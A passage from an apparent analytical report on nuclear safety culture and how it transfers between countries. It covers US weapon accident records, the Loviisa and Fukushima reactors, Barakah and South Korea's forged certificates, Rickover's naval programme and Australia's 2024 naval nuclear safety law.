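The people who needed the record did not always see it. When Schlosser showed the document to Bob Peurifoy and Bill Stevens, two of Sandia's leading safety engineers during the cold war, neither had seen it before, and they had never heard of many of the events. Other events were probably never written down. Harold Agnew told Schlosser that at a NATO base in 1960 he watched handlers who were unloading an atomic bomb pull out its arming wires, which started the arming sequence.

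This longer record gives a better test of what Pakistan's silence means. At the rate of about 1,000 events in ten years, Pakistan should have had roughly nine events by 2021, most of them minor. The chance of having none is less than one in a thousand. If outsiders know of no such events, either storage prevents nearly all of them or Pakistan does not disclose them. The second explanation is at least as likely, since Pakistan does not even publish the size of its arsenal.

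### When the records come out

Delays in disclosing incidents can make safety appear to improve. Suppose a country has two serious incidents every decade and each stays secret for 25 years. A list of known incidents would always end about 25 years before the present, so the country would appear to have stopped having them.

The last incident on Wildeford's list was in 1995. The improvement since then may be real, but the years without incidents are roughly those whose records researchers could not yet read. According to the forum discussion, the United States generally declassifies documents after 25 years, so many records from after 1997 would still have been closed in 2022. Conn (2016) warns that *Accidental Nuclear War*, a timeline of close calls, is probably very incomplete because it relies on declassified American events.

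Some events become public sooner. The American press reported the NORAD false alarm of 1979 within days, and Pakistan announced the crash of the Indian BrahMos missile the next day. The events disclosed late are mainly those that had no outside witnesses. The official list of 32 American accidents did not include five of them until 1981, and four of those five happened at sea or over water. One of these entries is still almost blank, with the date "Spring 1968" and a note that the details are classified.

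American openness also has limits. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Proposed Declassification of the Number of Nuclear Warheads in the U.S. Stockpile* (2000) records that the Pentagon opposed releasing more stockpile totals in 1992 and 1998. Without those totals, outsiders had to guess how many warheads could have had accidents, as well as how many accidents there were. CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table of unofficial estimates, puts the American stockpile in 1959 about a quarter above the official figure. Estimates for more secretive countries could easily be further off.

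### Comparisons that hold up

The most reliable comparison is between two periods in the United States. From 1950 to 1968 the country had 31 listed accidents in about 283,000 warhead-years. From 1969 to 1980 it had one, the Titan explosion at Damascus, Arkansas, in about 314,000 warhead-years. The accident rate fell by a factor of more than 30.

Secrecy is unlikely to explain a fall of that size. Government researchers compiled the list in the winter of 1980–81 from all available records of the armed services and the Energy Department, using one definition throughout. They admitted that reporting rules had varied more in the early years. Any missing accidents are therefore more likely to be early ones, which would make the real fall larger.

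Better safety culture is one possible cause, but probably not the main one. Aircraft were involved in 27 of the 32 accidents, and the United States stopped flying armed bombers on patrol in 1968. The comparison is strong evidence that keeping weapons off aircraft prevents accidents, which helps any state that stores its warheads, whether or not it learned to do so from another state.

The accident rate per warhead had also fallen earlier, by about 90% between the 1950s and 1960–68, but much of that fall came from growth in the average stockpile, which increased nearly eightfold. Accidents per year fell only from 1.9 to 1.3.

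The United States has officially had no Broken Arrow since 1980. At the 1950–80 rate, it would have had about 26 by 2023. This is good evidence that serious weapon accidents have become rarer, but it cannot show that custody is sound, because the custody failure at Minot was not classed as a Broken Arrow.

The ratio of minor to serious events is more useful than the total for comparing countries, because minor events should normally be far more common. A country that reports a few serious accidents and almost no minor ones probably has a weak reporting system. The American compilation has nearly 50 entries for every accident on the Pentagon's list from the same years, while Britain's 2003 list has 12 incidents and seven accidents. Different definitions explain some of the gap, but Britain's low ratio suggests that many minor events there went unrecorded or unpublished.

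Researchers can also compare detailed cases without knowing how many others are missing. Judging by three such cases alone, the United States, the first developer, responded worst. Its commands left their procedures unchanged after the near-accidents of October 1962, whereas the RAF punished officers after the bomb fell at Brüggen and Chinese engineers modified the release mechanism that had jammed on Yang's aircraft.

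## Imported reactors in Finland and Japan

Outsiders can find out far more about civil power reactors than about warheads. Operators publish the reactors' output and many of their faults, and after a serious accident investigators and courts question the staff. Finland and Japan both bought reactors from a superpower. Finland ordered Soviet reactors for Loviisa, on its south coast, but insisted on changing the design. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), Japan's largest utility, bought an American design for Fukushima Daiichi and changed much less of it. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three of the plant's reactors. The accident has the highest rating on the international scale, as Chernobyl does, though the US National Academies put the releases to the atmosphere at less than 15 per cent of Chernobyl's.

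### Soviet reactors with Western safety systems

Finland bought reactors from the Soviet Union mainly for diplomatic and trade reasons. The model on offer, the VVER-440, lacked the gas-tight containment building of Western plants, a strong shell that holds in radioactive steam if a cooling pipe bursts. Sjoblom and Toivola write in *Operations experience in Finland* that the negotiations of 1967–70 showed that Finnish safety requirements differed from Soviet practice in several respects. After extensive studies, the two sides agreed to add a containment. The pressure came from the Finnish side, where the state utility Imatran Voima and the radiation authorities could compare the Soviet approach with Western practice.

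The Soviet equipment was hard to fit inside a containment. Its six horizontal steam generators needed a wide building, and some components would not have survived the conditions inside an ordinary containment during an accident. Redesigning those components would have taken too long, so the engineers chose an ice condenser, which uses a store of ice to condense escaping steam and keep the pressure low. According to Fortum, which now owns the plant, manufacturers built the steel shell and the ice condensers under licence from the American firm Westinghouse, and the safety and control systems also came from the West.

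Loviisa has four emergency cooling pumps and four diesel generators for each safety function, any one of which is enough. It also has much more automation than the Soviet plants it was based on. The Finns did benefit from the habits of Soviet designers, who were cautious about stress on materials and made many components larger than a Western manufacturer would have. As a result, conditions in the reactor change more slowly when something goes wrong.

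Construction times give a rough idea of how much the Finnish requirements delayed the work. Loviisa 1 took almost six years from the start of construction in 1971 to its first power in February 1977. Kola 1, a Soviet plant of the same family without a Western containment, took about three years. The Finnish requirements therefore added at most about three years, and probably less, because some of the difference would have come from building Finland's first nuclear power station with companies from many countries.

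The plant has performed well. By 1986 its reactors were shutting down unexpectedly less than once a year. The operator repaired faulty safety components within three days or shut the plant down, and retrained its operators on a simulator for ten days a year. After the accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, it also added instruments to measure hydrogen and radiation, although that plant had a different make of reactor. Sjoblom worked at Loviisa, so he had reason to praise it, but later figures support his account. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Finland* reports that Finnish reactors have produced over 90 per cent of their maximum possible output across their lifetimes.

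Staff at Finland's other plant, Olkiluoto, which has Swedish reactors, also reported incidents. They wrote a special report on any rule violation or other event important to safety, usually one or two a year for each reactor. After they found a broken part in one emergency diesel, they inspected all the diesels at both reactors, found more cracks and had every part of that type replaced.

Finland cannot have learned this openness from its Soviet supplier, which at the time was still hiding the K-19 accident. Loviisa is therefore better evidence that a buyer can develop its own safety culture than that a seller can pass one on. It is weaker evidence about how well such a culture prepares a plant for rare disasters, because Loviisa has never faced anything like the Fukushima tsunami.

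Loviisa supplied about 10 per cent of Finland's electricity in 2024. Fortum plans to run both reactors until 2050, and Engineering News' *Loviisa nuclear power plant modernisation, Finland* puts the cost of extending their lives at about €1 billion. Work to modernise the turbines was due to start in 2026. The plant no longer depends entirely on Russia for fuel, since Westinghouse has delivered its first batch.

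### The American plant at Fukushima

TEPCO ordered its first reactor from General Electric as a finished plant, and it began operating in 1971. The utility did make one large change to the site, where engineers cut a coastal bluff from about 35 metres above the sea to 10 metres for the first four reactors. This put the buildings on bedrock and made it easier to land heavy equipment and pump in seawater for cooling. The engineers expected a tsunami of about three metres, based on a wave that had crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960, so a height of 10 metres appeared to leave a wide margin.

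The American design placed emergency generators in the basement, which protects them from high winds, but on a low coast the basement floods first. According to Okuyama (2026), in *TEPCO and its governance*, three reactors had all their emergency generators underground in 2011. Others had an extra air-cooled generator on the ground floor, but this helped little where the switchboards that distributed its power were in the basement. Only Unit 6's air-cooled generator could still supply electricity after the tsunami, and it saved Units 5 and 6.

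Fukushima had many backups, but most were in the same place, so a single flood could disable them. Sandia's engineers had tried to design warheads so that no single event could disable several safeguards at once. TEPCO bought the American hardware unchanged, along with a layout chosen for other conditions. It knew the site best and was best placed to ask whether the layout suited it.

### Falsified inspections and the regulator's ministry

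In August 2002 TEPCO admitted that its staff had falsified or concealed inspection findings at its nuclear plants, including cracks in the metal shrouds around reactor cores. Kei Sugaoka, an inspector who had worked for General Electric, had written to the Japanese authorities with the information two years earlier, and officials disclosed his identity to TEPCO while they investigated. The company's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 it had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks.

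TEPCO acknowledged in its 2013 reform plan that it had treated the scandal as a failure of communication and problem-solving, and had not asked whether its safety culture was deteriorating. The scandal is strong evidence of weak incident reporting because it came out well before the accident and so could not be a product of hindsight.

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) supervised TEPCO. Japan had set it up in 2001 inside the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. NISA had legal powers over the plants, but its oversight was not independent, because its parent ministry wanted the reactors to run.

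This arrangement had an American precedent. When TEPCO ordered its first reactor in the 1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The United States separated the two jobs in 1975 by creating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Japan had no independent American regulator to copy in the 1960s, but it did by 2001 and chose a different arrangement. Finland's trade ministry also issued the licences for Loviisa, but the radiation safety centre that reviewed the plant belonged to a different ministry.

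TEPCO was also powerful enough to influence what officials published. On 3 March 2011 its engineers met staff of the government's earthquake research office, who had drafted a warning that huge tsunamis had repeatedly struck the coast as far south as central Fukushima. TEPCO asked them to change the wording. A draft dated 8 March, three days before the 2011 tsunami, said there was not enough data to tell whether the type of earthquake that caused one of the earlier tsunamis had recurred. The company says it only wanted the text to be accurate.

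### The 15.7-metre estimate

In 2002 the same government office had concluded that a large tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. TEPCO's existing method assumed none would occur there. In spring 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that, if the office was right, a wave of up to 15.7 metres could hit Fukushima Daiichi, whose design allowed for less than six metres.

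TEPCO's tsunami specialists began to plan a seawall and a breakwater. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to keep the old figure for the time being and ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question. Makoto Takao, a manager among the specialists, later testified that he "lost heart". His superior, Toshiaki Sakai, saw the decision as buying time. Another manager admitted to prosecutors that there had been no particular scientific grounds for rejecting the specialists' view.

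The delay then prevented other work. In 2009 the specialists proposed a team from several departments to examine countermeasures. Sakai raised the idea with a colleague, who asked how busy manufacturers could design anything while the height of the water was under study. Sakai had to agree. He had also encouraged his staff to take up smoking, because the smoking room was one of the few places where they could talk to senior engineers.

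Okuyama compares the risk with what TEPCO told the public. By the end of 2010 its engineers may have known that a tsunami higher than the 10-metre site was likely slightly less than once in 10,000 years. If water covered the site, damage to the core and containment was close to certain. Let *f* be the yearly chance of such a wave and *d* the chance that it causes this damage. The yearly risk is then about

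*f* × *d* ≈ 10⁻⁴ × 1 = 10⁻⁴.

The published estimate of containment failure, which left out earthquakes and tsunamis, was nearly 10,000 times lower, at 1.0 to 1.5 times in 100 million years. Okuyama suggests that watertight doors, higher air intakes and generators on high ground could have reduced *d* to between a tenth and a hundredth. At a hundredth, the risk would fall to about 10⁻⁶, the level at which nuclear designers generally feel able to ignore a hazard.

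Walske's limit for warheads did not let designers count on accidents being rare, whereas TEPCO relied on the tsunami being rare and did little to prepare for its consequences. The estimates of tsunami frequency were uncertain because they combined the differing opinions of a panel of specialists, and TEPCO says the method was still under development. But uncertainty was a poor reason to avoid cheap precautions. The Japan Atomic Power Company, which had heard about TEPCO's thinking in July 2008, had tsunami barriers fitted to buildings at its Tokai Daini plant by September 2009 for 33 million yen, roughly $350,000 at the time. The 2011 wave did not reach those buildings, so nobody knows how well the barriers would have worked.

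Carnegie Endowment (2012) judged that the accident could have been prevented if TEPCO and NISA had followed the best international practice. Japanese courts have been less certain that it was preventable. In 2022 the Supreme Court found the state not liable for failing to order protection, because the tsunami was larger than estimated and came from a different direction, so a seawall would probably not have stopped it. In March 2025 the court upheld the acquittal of Muto and another former executive. The tsunami's direction is a good reason to doubt that a seawall would have worked, but a much weaker excuse for the lack of watertight doors.

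Money may also explain the delay. An earthquake in 2007 had shut Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO's largest plant, and the company was making losses. Waltz expects owners of dangerous technology to be careful because they would suffer the consequences, but Japanese law promised state help to a utility after a nuclear accident. By July 2020 TEPCO had paid 9.5 trillion yen in compensation and received 9.4 trillion yen through a public body. TEPCO is supposed to repay that money over many years.

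### American measures that stopped at NISA

After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for an explosion or fire that destroyed a large part of the site. Section B.5.b of the 2002 order covered damage of the kind a large airliner could cause, according to Nautilus Institute's *Potential insider threat against Japanese nuclear facilities*. American operators bought portable pumps and wrote instructions for cooling a reactor without its normal power supply, which would also be useful after a flood.

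American officials briefed NISA on these measures in 2006 and 2008. A NISA official quoted in The Japan Times' *NRC briefed NISA on contingencies Tepco in dark* (2012) said the Americans barred the visitors from taking notes, gave them nothing in writing and forbade them to tell anyone outside the agency, including the utilities. The measures were meant to defeat terrorists, so the NRC had a reason for secrecy.

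This explains why TEPCO never received the American instructions, but not why NISA failed to write its own. The Soviet Union had built coded locks knowing little more than that they existed, and a portable pump needs even less explanation. NISA could have told utilities to prepare for a long power failure without mentioning terrorists or the United States. The Diet commission, which Japan's parliament set up to investigate the accident, blamed the regulators' "negative attitude" to new knowledge from abroad. The NRC later compared American and Japanese rules and found that the Japanese rules apparently did not address a complete loss of alternating current at a plant.

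At Fukushima Daiichi, staff had neither procedures nor training for losing both AC and DC power. They took batteries from their own cars and drove to hardware shops as far as 70 kilometres away. Enough batteries arrived only on the night of 14 March, more than three days after the tsunami. Large fire engines for pumping seawater had reached the site that morning.

The American measures might have shortened these delays, but they were no guarantee, because even the first developer was letting parts of them lapse. When NRC inspectors checked American plants in spring 2011, they found that some had not kept the emergency equipment or procedures in good order.

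### Onagawa and the "Made in Japan" explanation

Kiyoshi Kurokawa, the chairman of the Diet commission, wrote that the Fukushima disaster was "Made in Japan". He traced it to conventions of Japanese culture such as reflexive obedience and reluctance to question authority. According to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'*, the commission's summary blamed the culture itself rather than any particular organisation. Ikeda (2012), in *Was the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident “Made in Japan”?*, points out that the passage appears in the English version of the report but not in the Japanese version.

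The Onagawa plant, up the coast from Fukushima Daiichi, is a useful comparison because a different Japanese company, Tohoku Electric, ran similar boiling water reactors there under the same regulator. Onagawa was about 60 kilometres closer to the epicentre, according to an article reprinted as DOAM's *Culture of safety*. Obonai, Watanabe and Hirata (2014), in *Successful Cold Shutdown of Onagawa*, report that it experienced the strongest ground shaking of any plant and a tsunami comparable to the one at Fukushima Daiichi. Some equipment was damaged, but the plant released no radioactive material.

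| | Fukushima Daiichi | Fukushima Daini | Onagawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | TEPCO | TEPCO | Tohoku Electric |
| Height of site | 10 m (Units 1–4), 13 m (Units 5–6) | 12 m | 14.8 m before the earthquake |
| Height of tsunami | About 13 m | About 9 m, higher in places | 13 to 14.3 m |
| Outside power after the earthquake | None | One line | One line |
| Outcome | Three meltdowns | Cold shutdown | Cold shutdown |

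A trait that Japanese companies share cannot explain why Fukushima Daiichi melted down and Onagawa did not. Ryu and Meshkati (2014), in *Why You Haven't Heard About Onagawa Nuclear Power Station*, attribute the difference to the two companies' safety cultures. Their article began as a student's term paper, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2014) published a version. Before building Onagawa, Tohoku Electric surveyed the coast, simulated tsunamis and chose a much higher site than early predictions required. *Nuclear is normal*, by the pro-nuclear campaign group Energy for Humanity, gives much of the credit to Yanosuke Hirai, a vice-president of the company.

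Company culture does not easily explain why Fukushima Daini survived, because TEPCO ran that plant too. The Japan Times' *Culture of safety can make or break nuclear power plants* (2014) credits the "heroic efforts" of Daini's staff with bringing all four reactors to a cold shutdown. But Daini and Onagawa both had a working power line, partly through luck. Onagawa's margin was also thin, because the earthquake lowered the ground there by about a metre. If Hirai had lost the argument over the site, Onagawa's operator might have had a meltdown even with otherwise similar habits.

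TEPCO's conduct before the tsunami, in the inspection scandal and the decisions of 2008 and 2009, is therefore better evidence against it. Okuyama thinks TEPCO had an unusually strong form of the deference that Kurokawa describes, but calls it a leap to treat this as uniquely Japanese. He compares Muto's decision to one made the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, when managers at the American rocket manufacturer Morton Thiokol overruled engineers who opposed the launch.

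National institutions explain more than national character does. Every Japanese operator had the same weak regulator, so each company's tsunami defences depended largely on its own judgement. Tohoku Electric and Japan Atomic Power showed better judgement than TEPCO. Japan could also replace its regulator by passing a law, a remedy better suited to a weak institution than to a problem in the whole country's culture.

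### INPO, WANO and international reviews

The nuclear industry had spent three decades trying to spread good safety habits. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. INPO sends experienced staff from other companies to inspect and grade each plant. Chief executives learn how their plants rank against others, and the industry's insurer charges owners more if a plant does badly. A utility that ignores the criticism also risks action by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close the plant.

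Operators from many countries founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, after Chernobyl, to run similar reviews worldwide. The IAEA also sends review teams, but only when a government invites them. Both organisations can give advice more easily than they can pressure anyone to follow it. WANO keeps its reports confidential and cannot shut a reactor. Before 2011, its reviews concentrated on how staff ran a plant and paid little attention to whether the design suited the site.

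TEPCO admitted in its reform plan that some employees tried to ensure that WANO and the company's own auditors found nothing to criticise, instead of using criticism to improve. This approach to peer review was a form of the mechanical compliance that the IAEA had warned about in 1991.

An international team also reviewed NISA in 2007. It found that the agency was independent of the nuclear promoters in practice and suggested that the law could state this more clearly. A short visit at the government's invitation was probably a poor test of how NISA would behave under pressure from a powerful utility.

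In December 1999 a storm flooded parts of the Blayais nuclear plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment, and the French operator strengthened its flood defences. Japanese companies could learn about the event, but nobody required them to check their own basements for flood risk, and oversight was too weak to make TEPCO act on what was reported.

### TEPCO after the disaster

Japan abolished NISA in 2012 and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, outside the economy ministry. The new regulator wrote much stricter rules, but its inspections were slower to improve. According to Fox News' *Japan to raise nuke safety check competency per IAEA review*, an IAEA team found in 2016 that inspections were inflexible and that inspectors lacked free access to plants. Japan had 150 inspectors with two weeks' training, while the United States had 1,000 with two years'. The authority promised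 to nearly double its inspection staff and send some inspectors to the United States for training.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority has since used its powers against TEPCO. In September 2020 an employee entered a restricted area at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa with someone else's identity card, and in January 2021 the company reported that equipment for detecting intruders had partly failed. The authority judged that the failures could have led to a serious situation and barred TEPCO from loading fuel at the plant until December 2023. Despite the tsunami risk, NISA had never stopped the company from operating.

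Japanese operators still treat meeting the rules as the goal. TEPCO now keeps 42 fire engines at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, mostly alike and parked in two areas. A company executive told Okuyama that this number was "extremely irrational", but that TEPCO had gone along with the regulator because the engines were cheap. American operators share two national depots that can send pumps and generators to any plant within 24 hours, with standard connections so that the equipment fits. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) calls the Japanese approach "homework", because operators complete the tasks the regulator sets and believe that this makes them safe.

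Tohoku Electric restarted a reactor at Onagawa in October 2024. In January 2026, TEPCO restarted Unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its first reactor to run since the disaster. TEPCO shut it down within about a day because of an alarm in the control rod system, and started it again in February. An estimated 880 tonnes of melted fuel and debris remained inside the three damaged reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO said in 2025 that it did not expect to begin large-scale removal before 2037.

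## Buying training and regulation in the Emirates and Australia

TEPCO bought American reactors, but Japan had no regulator that could make the company listen to its own engineers. Two later buyers have tried to acquire safety discipline along with the hardware. The United Arab Emirates, which had no nuclear industry, hired foreigners to help run and license its Korean reactors. Australia plans to buy nuclear-powered submarines and is sending sailors and workers to learn in the American and British programmes before the first one arrives.

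### Korean reactors and a new regulator

In 2009 the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC), a state company, ordered four reactors from the Korea Electric Power Corporation (Kepco) for a site at Barakah, on the coast west of Abu Dhabi. MIT Technology Review's *How greed and corruption blew up South Korea's nuclear industry* puts the contract at $18.6 billion, the biggest reactor deal up to then. The APR-1400 reactors were a Korean development of an American design, so the seller had itself once acquired reactor technology.

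The Emirates also set up the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) in 2009, with the power to refuse a plant an operating licence. Its first director-general, William Travers, had been the senior staff official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But the plant's owner and its regulator both belonged to the state, so foreign experts could enforce their standards only if the government accepted the consequences.

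ENEC accepted a long delay to its first reactor, which it had planned to start in 2017. In May of that year it postponed the start by a year because Nawah, its joint venture with Kepco to run the plant, had no operating licence, according to Arab News' *UAE delays start-up of first nuclear plant as operator not ready* (2017). In 2018 Nawah reviewed its readiness and moved fuel loading to late 2019 or early 2020. World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 start-up schedule revised for operator training* reports that the company said it needed the time to finish training its operators and obtain approvals. The first 15 operators certified by FANR had taken a three-year course, according to World Nuclear News' *First Barakah operators receive regulatory certification*.

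FANR issued the licence in February 2020, almost five years after ENEC applied. World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence* says the regulator had reviewed 14,000 pages, carried out more than 185 inspections and asked for about 2,000 further pieces of information. By then the expensive new reactor had stood idle for nearly two years, counting from the March 2018 completion date given in World Nuclear News' *FANR in final stages of Barakah licensing process*, or longer, counting from May 2017, when ENEC called it complete.

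The delay is good evidence that the Emirates had acquired more than hardware, because a rushed owner would have pressed for an earlier start. Untrained operators may not have been the whole reason for it. NucNet's *Startup of unit is now about two years behind schedule* notes that ENEC did not explain the delay, and FANR's questions covered the reactor's design as well as its crew. The crews also had no working APR-1400 to learn on until 2016, when the first one started up in South Korea.

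Foreigners still filled most of the qualified control-room jobs when FANR licensed the fourth reactor in 2023. According to World Nuclear News' *Fourth Barakah unit receives operating licence*, FANR had by then certified 215 operators for the plant, of whom 78 were Emirati. Emiratis had taken over a larger share of the regulator's work, making up 90 per cent of the team that reviewed the last licence application.

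Hiring experienced operators is a quick way to acquire tacit knowledge, but the organisation can lose it when they leave. A foreign operator may hesitate to report a supervisor's mistake if his right to live in the country depends on his job, though he can find work elsewhere and has a professional reputation to protect. ENEC arranged voluntary reviews by the IAEA and the World Association of Nuclear Operators, according to NucNet's *UAE announces delay to Barakah 1 commissioning*, but visiting reviewers may not notice what staff are afraid to say.

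### Forged certificates in South Korea

A reactor has thousands of safety-related parts, and a buyer cannot retest them all, so the buyer relies on certificates stating that a laboratory has checked each type of part. In November 2012 the South Korean government revealed that suppliers had forged some of these certificates. A Kepco executive said that the effect on the Emirati contract would be "insignificant" because the parts were not essential to the reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *Korea probes forged quality certificates*.

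In May 2013 a separate investigation undermined his reassurance when it found forged documents for control cables at four Korean reactors. In an accident, these cables carry signals between the control room and systems such as cooling. World Nuclear News' *New component issues idle Korean reactors* reports that the country's nuclear safety commission ordered two of the reactors offline and kept the other two shut, although the government feared power shortages.

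Officials then went through old paperwork. World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal* gives the results:

| Reactors checked | Test documents | Forged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 reactors | 22,000 | 277 | 1.3% |
| 8 more, five of them under construction | 218,000 | 2,010 | 0.9% |

Some of the parts with forged certificates were also defective. Cables at Shin Kori 3 and 4, the first two APR-1400 reactors, failed when engineers re-evaluated them. Power Magazine reported that replacing about 920 kilometres of cable would delay the reactors by at least six months to a year. The Emirati operators therefore had to wait longer for a working plant of the same design as theirs.

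Checks by the supplier, the testing laboratory and the designer had all failed because of bribery and the wish to save time and money. The New York Times' *Scandal in South Korea Over Nuclear Revelations* (2013) reports that prosecutors accused people at a testing company of faking safety tests, and people at the state-financed design company of taking bribes to accept the parts. A later audit found that six state-approved certifiers had not tested parts adequately, according to Eco-Business' *Audit finds fake certificates for parts in nuclear plants*.

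Courts sentenced 68 people, including the former head of Kepco's nuclear subsidiary, to a total of 253 years in prison. Law in Action's *From Nuclear Powerhouse to Nuclear Mafia*, which excerpts the MIT Technology Review article, adds that several faulty parts reached the Emirati plant. A Canadian adviser at Barakah said the Emiratis "lost complete faith in the Korean supply chain". It is unclear who found those parts or how important they were to safety.

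The Emirates had therefore imported a weakness along with the reactors. A new regulator can question the design and examine the operators, but most of the evidence about parts comes from the seller's country. South Korea's own oversight eventually worked, since its regulator shut reactors at an awkward time and its courts punished senior people. In a similar case, by contrast, Japan's regulator had given an informant's name to TEPCO.

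### Rickover's naval reactors

Australia is learning from the US Navy, a first developer with a much better reputation. Hyman Rickover, an engineering officer, ran its reactor programme from the late 1940s until 1982. The programme's first submarine, Nautilus, went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955. The Navy has since operated hundreds of reactors without any publicly known accident that damaged a core or released much radioactivity.

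Rickover began by interviewing officer candidates himself, often trying to unsettle them, and turned away many with good records. Those he accepted spent about six months in a classroom and another six operating a training reactor under supervision. They had to qualify again on each ship they joined, and examiners regularly came aboard to test whole crews. The programme still trains its officers in much the same way.

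Rickover also put all technical authority in one office, now called Naval Reactors. It approves the design, parts, operating procedures and training, and stays responsible for each reactor until disposal. Its representatives in shipyards report directly to headquarters, so a yard manager who is behind schedule cannot overrule them. Rickover held posts in both the Navy and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which made it hard for an admiral to overrule him. A presidential order in 1982 preserved this dual role and gave his successors eight-year terms.

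Naval Reactors is independent of the officers who command submarines, but its oversight is not strictly independent because it inspects reactors that it also designed and approved. Its discipline did not at first extend to the rest of the submarine. After USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, probably because a seawater pipe failed, the Navy had to create a separate safety programme for hulls and piping. Even in the organisation where these habits began, they last only if somebody keeps checking. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on USS Hampton had skipped daily checks of the reactor's water chemistry and falsified the records.

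### The reactor America sold to Britain

The 1958 agreement that gave Britain access to American warhead designs also allowed it to buy one submarine reactor. Rickover wanted the sale to be a commercial contract between two companies, Westinghouse and Rolls-Royce, and expected the British to manage without American help afterwards. The reactor powered HMS Dreadnought, which entered service in 1963. Britain fitted later submarines with its own reactors, beginning with HMS Valiant in 1966.

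Britain has had no reactor accident at sea comparable to the one on the Soviet submarine K-19. Unlike the British, K-19's designers had no American reactor or instructors to learn from, which fits the idea that buying from a careful developer helps. But the Soviet Union and Russia built about 250 nuclear submarines and Britain only about 30, so Soviet crews had many more chances of an accident, and Soviet yards were also more rushed.

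Britain's naval reactor programme has had problems too. In 2000 HMS Tireless leaked reactor coolant through a cracked pipe and spent about a year in Gibraltar for repairs, and the Royal Navy recalled its other attack submarines for inspection. In January 2012 radioactivity appeared in the cooling water of a naval test reactor in Scotland, but the government did not tell the public until March 2014. Britain had acquired a sound reactor and the skill to improve it, but was still slow to report problems to outsiders.

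### Australians in allied submarines and shipyards

Australia announced its submarine partnership with Britain and the United States, known as AUKUS, in 2021. It plans to buy three to five American Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s and then build a new class with Britain. Its partners will supply the reactors as sealed units that need no refuelling, so Australia will avoid that hazardous work.

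The training began years before delivery. *First Australian officers graduate from U.S. Navy nuclear power school* (Ziezulewicz, 2023) reported the first graduations in July 2023. Australian sailors have also learned maintenance at the Pearl Harbor shipyard. *Royal Australian Navy Maintainers Learn U.S. Submarine Sustainment* (Seapower Magazine, 2026) describes one of them taking a pressure valve apart for testing, and *Royal Australian Navy divers train at Pearl Harbor* (Seapower Magazine, 2026) describes divers working inside flooded ballast tanks. In early 2026, Australians joined British engineers to maintain HMS Anson in Western Australia, according to the UK government's *UK submarine arrives in Australia in AUKUS partnership first*.

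Of the acquirers in these cases, Australia has come closest to learning safety habits by sharing the first developer's daily work. An Australian who works beside an American for a year can see what the American does when a reading looks odd or a job is late, which no manual can teach. China's nuclear material specialists learned similarly, during long stays at American laboratories. But most public accounts of the Australian training come from the navies and governments running it. They describe skills and milestones but contain little about trainees who failed or mistakes that trainees reported.

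Australia will find it harder to copy Rickover's selection of officers than his courses. He could reject many good officers because he had a large navy to choose from, while Australia has few people with nuclear experience. Tilman Ruff, a campaigner against nuclear weapons, told a Senate inquiry that such people "don't grow on trees". The submarine programme, the new naval regulator and the existing civilian regulator all need them. Australia probably can't rely on foreign recruits as much as the Emirates did, because naval reactor designs are secret. Singsit (2026), in *Australia commits $60m workforce package for AUKUS*, reports another A$88 million over six years to expand the workforce.

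### A law that covers culture

The *Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Act 2024* created a regulator for Australia's nuclear-powered submarines and the places where they are built and maintained. The regulator began work on 1 November 2025, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *An AUKUS milestone* (2025). Its head, Michael Drake, came from the maritime safety authority, according to Baird Maritime's *New government body to provide oversight of Australia's naval nuclear propulsion capabilities*.

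Nobody may build, operate or maintain an Australian nuclear submarine without authority under a licence. The regulator can attach conditions to a licence, including conditions on an organisation's "culture relating to nuclear safety", and must suspend the licence if it is satisfied that safety requires it. An inspector can order a dangerous activity to stop when someone is breaking the law or is likely to break it. A person who knowingly disobeys can go to prison for seven years. Inspectors can also demand to board an Australian submarine, even one under way.

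Licence holders must immediately report nuclear safety incidents to the regulator, including events that could have caused a serious environmental incident but did not. People must answer an inspector's questions, but prosecutors generally cannot use the answers against them, which should make it easier to answer honestly.

Parliament will hear much less. The regulator must report to it within three sitting days, but only on incidents that kill someone, cause serious injury or illness, or seriously harm the environment. The regulator may leave out information that could harm national security. Near-accidents need not become public, so outsiders may have as much trouble judging the Australian navy as they have had judging other armed forces.

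The penalties are also weaker than they look. Courts can convict the Australian government as an operator, but the law makes its fines "notional", and the finance minister can just move money between government accounts. The threat of prison for individuals is probably a stronger deterrent.

### The dispute over independence

The regulator reports to the Defence Minister, who is also responsible for the submarines. The Australian Parliament's *Key issues and Committee view*, from the Senate inquiry into the bill, records arguments for and against this arrangement. Defence officials said a regulator had to understand military operations and that independence was a matter of degree. The committee agreed and noted that Britain and the United States also have separate naval regulators.

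The Australian Greens, a party opposed to the submarine purchase, replied in a dissenting report that the comparison left out the civilians.

| | United States | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval reactor regulator | Naval Reactors | Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator | Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Regulator |
| Where it sits | Navy and Energy Department | Ministry of Defence | Defence portfolio |
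| Civilian role | The Energy Department helps to run it | A civilian regulator oversees some defence work | The law requires none |

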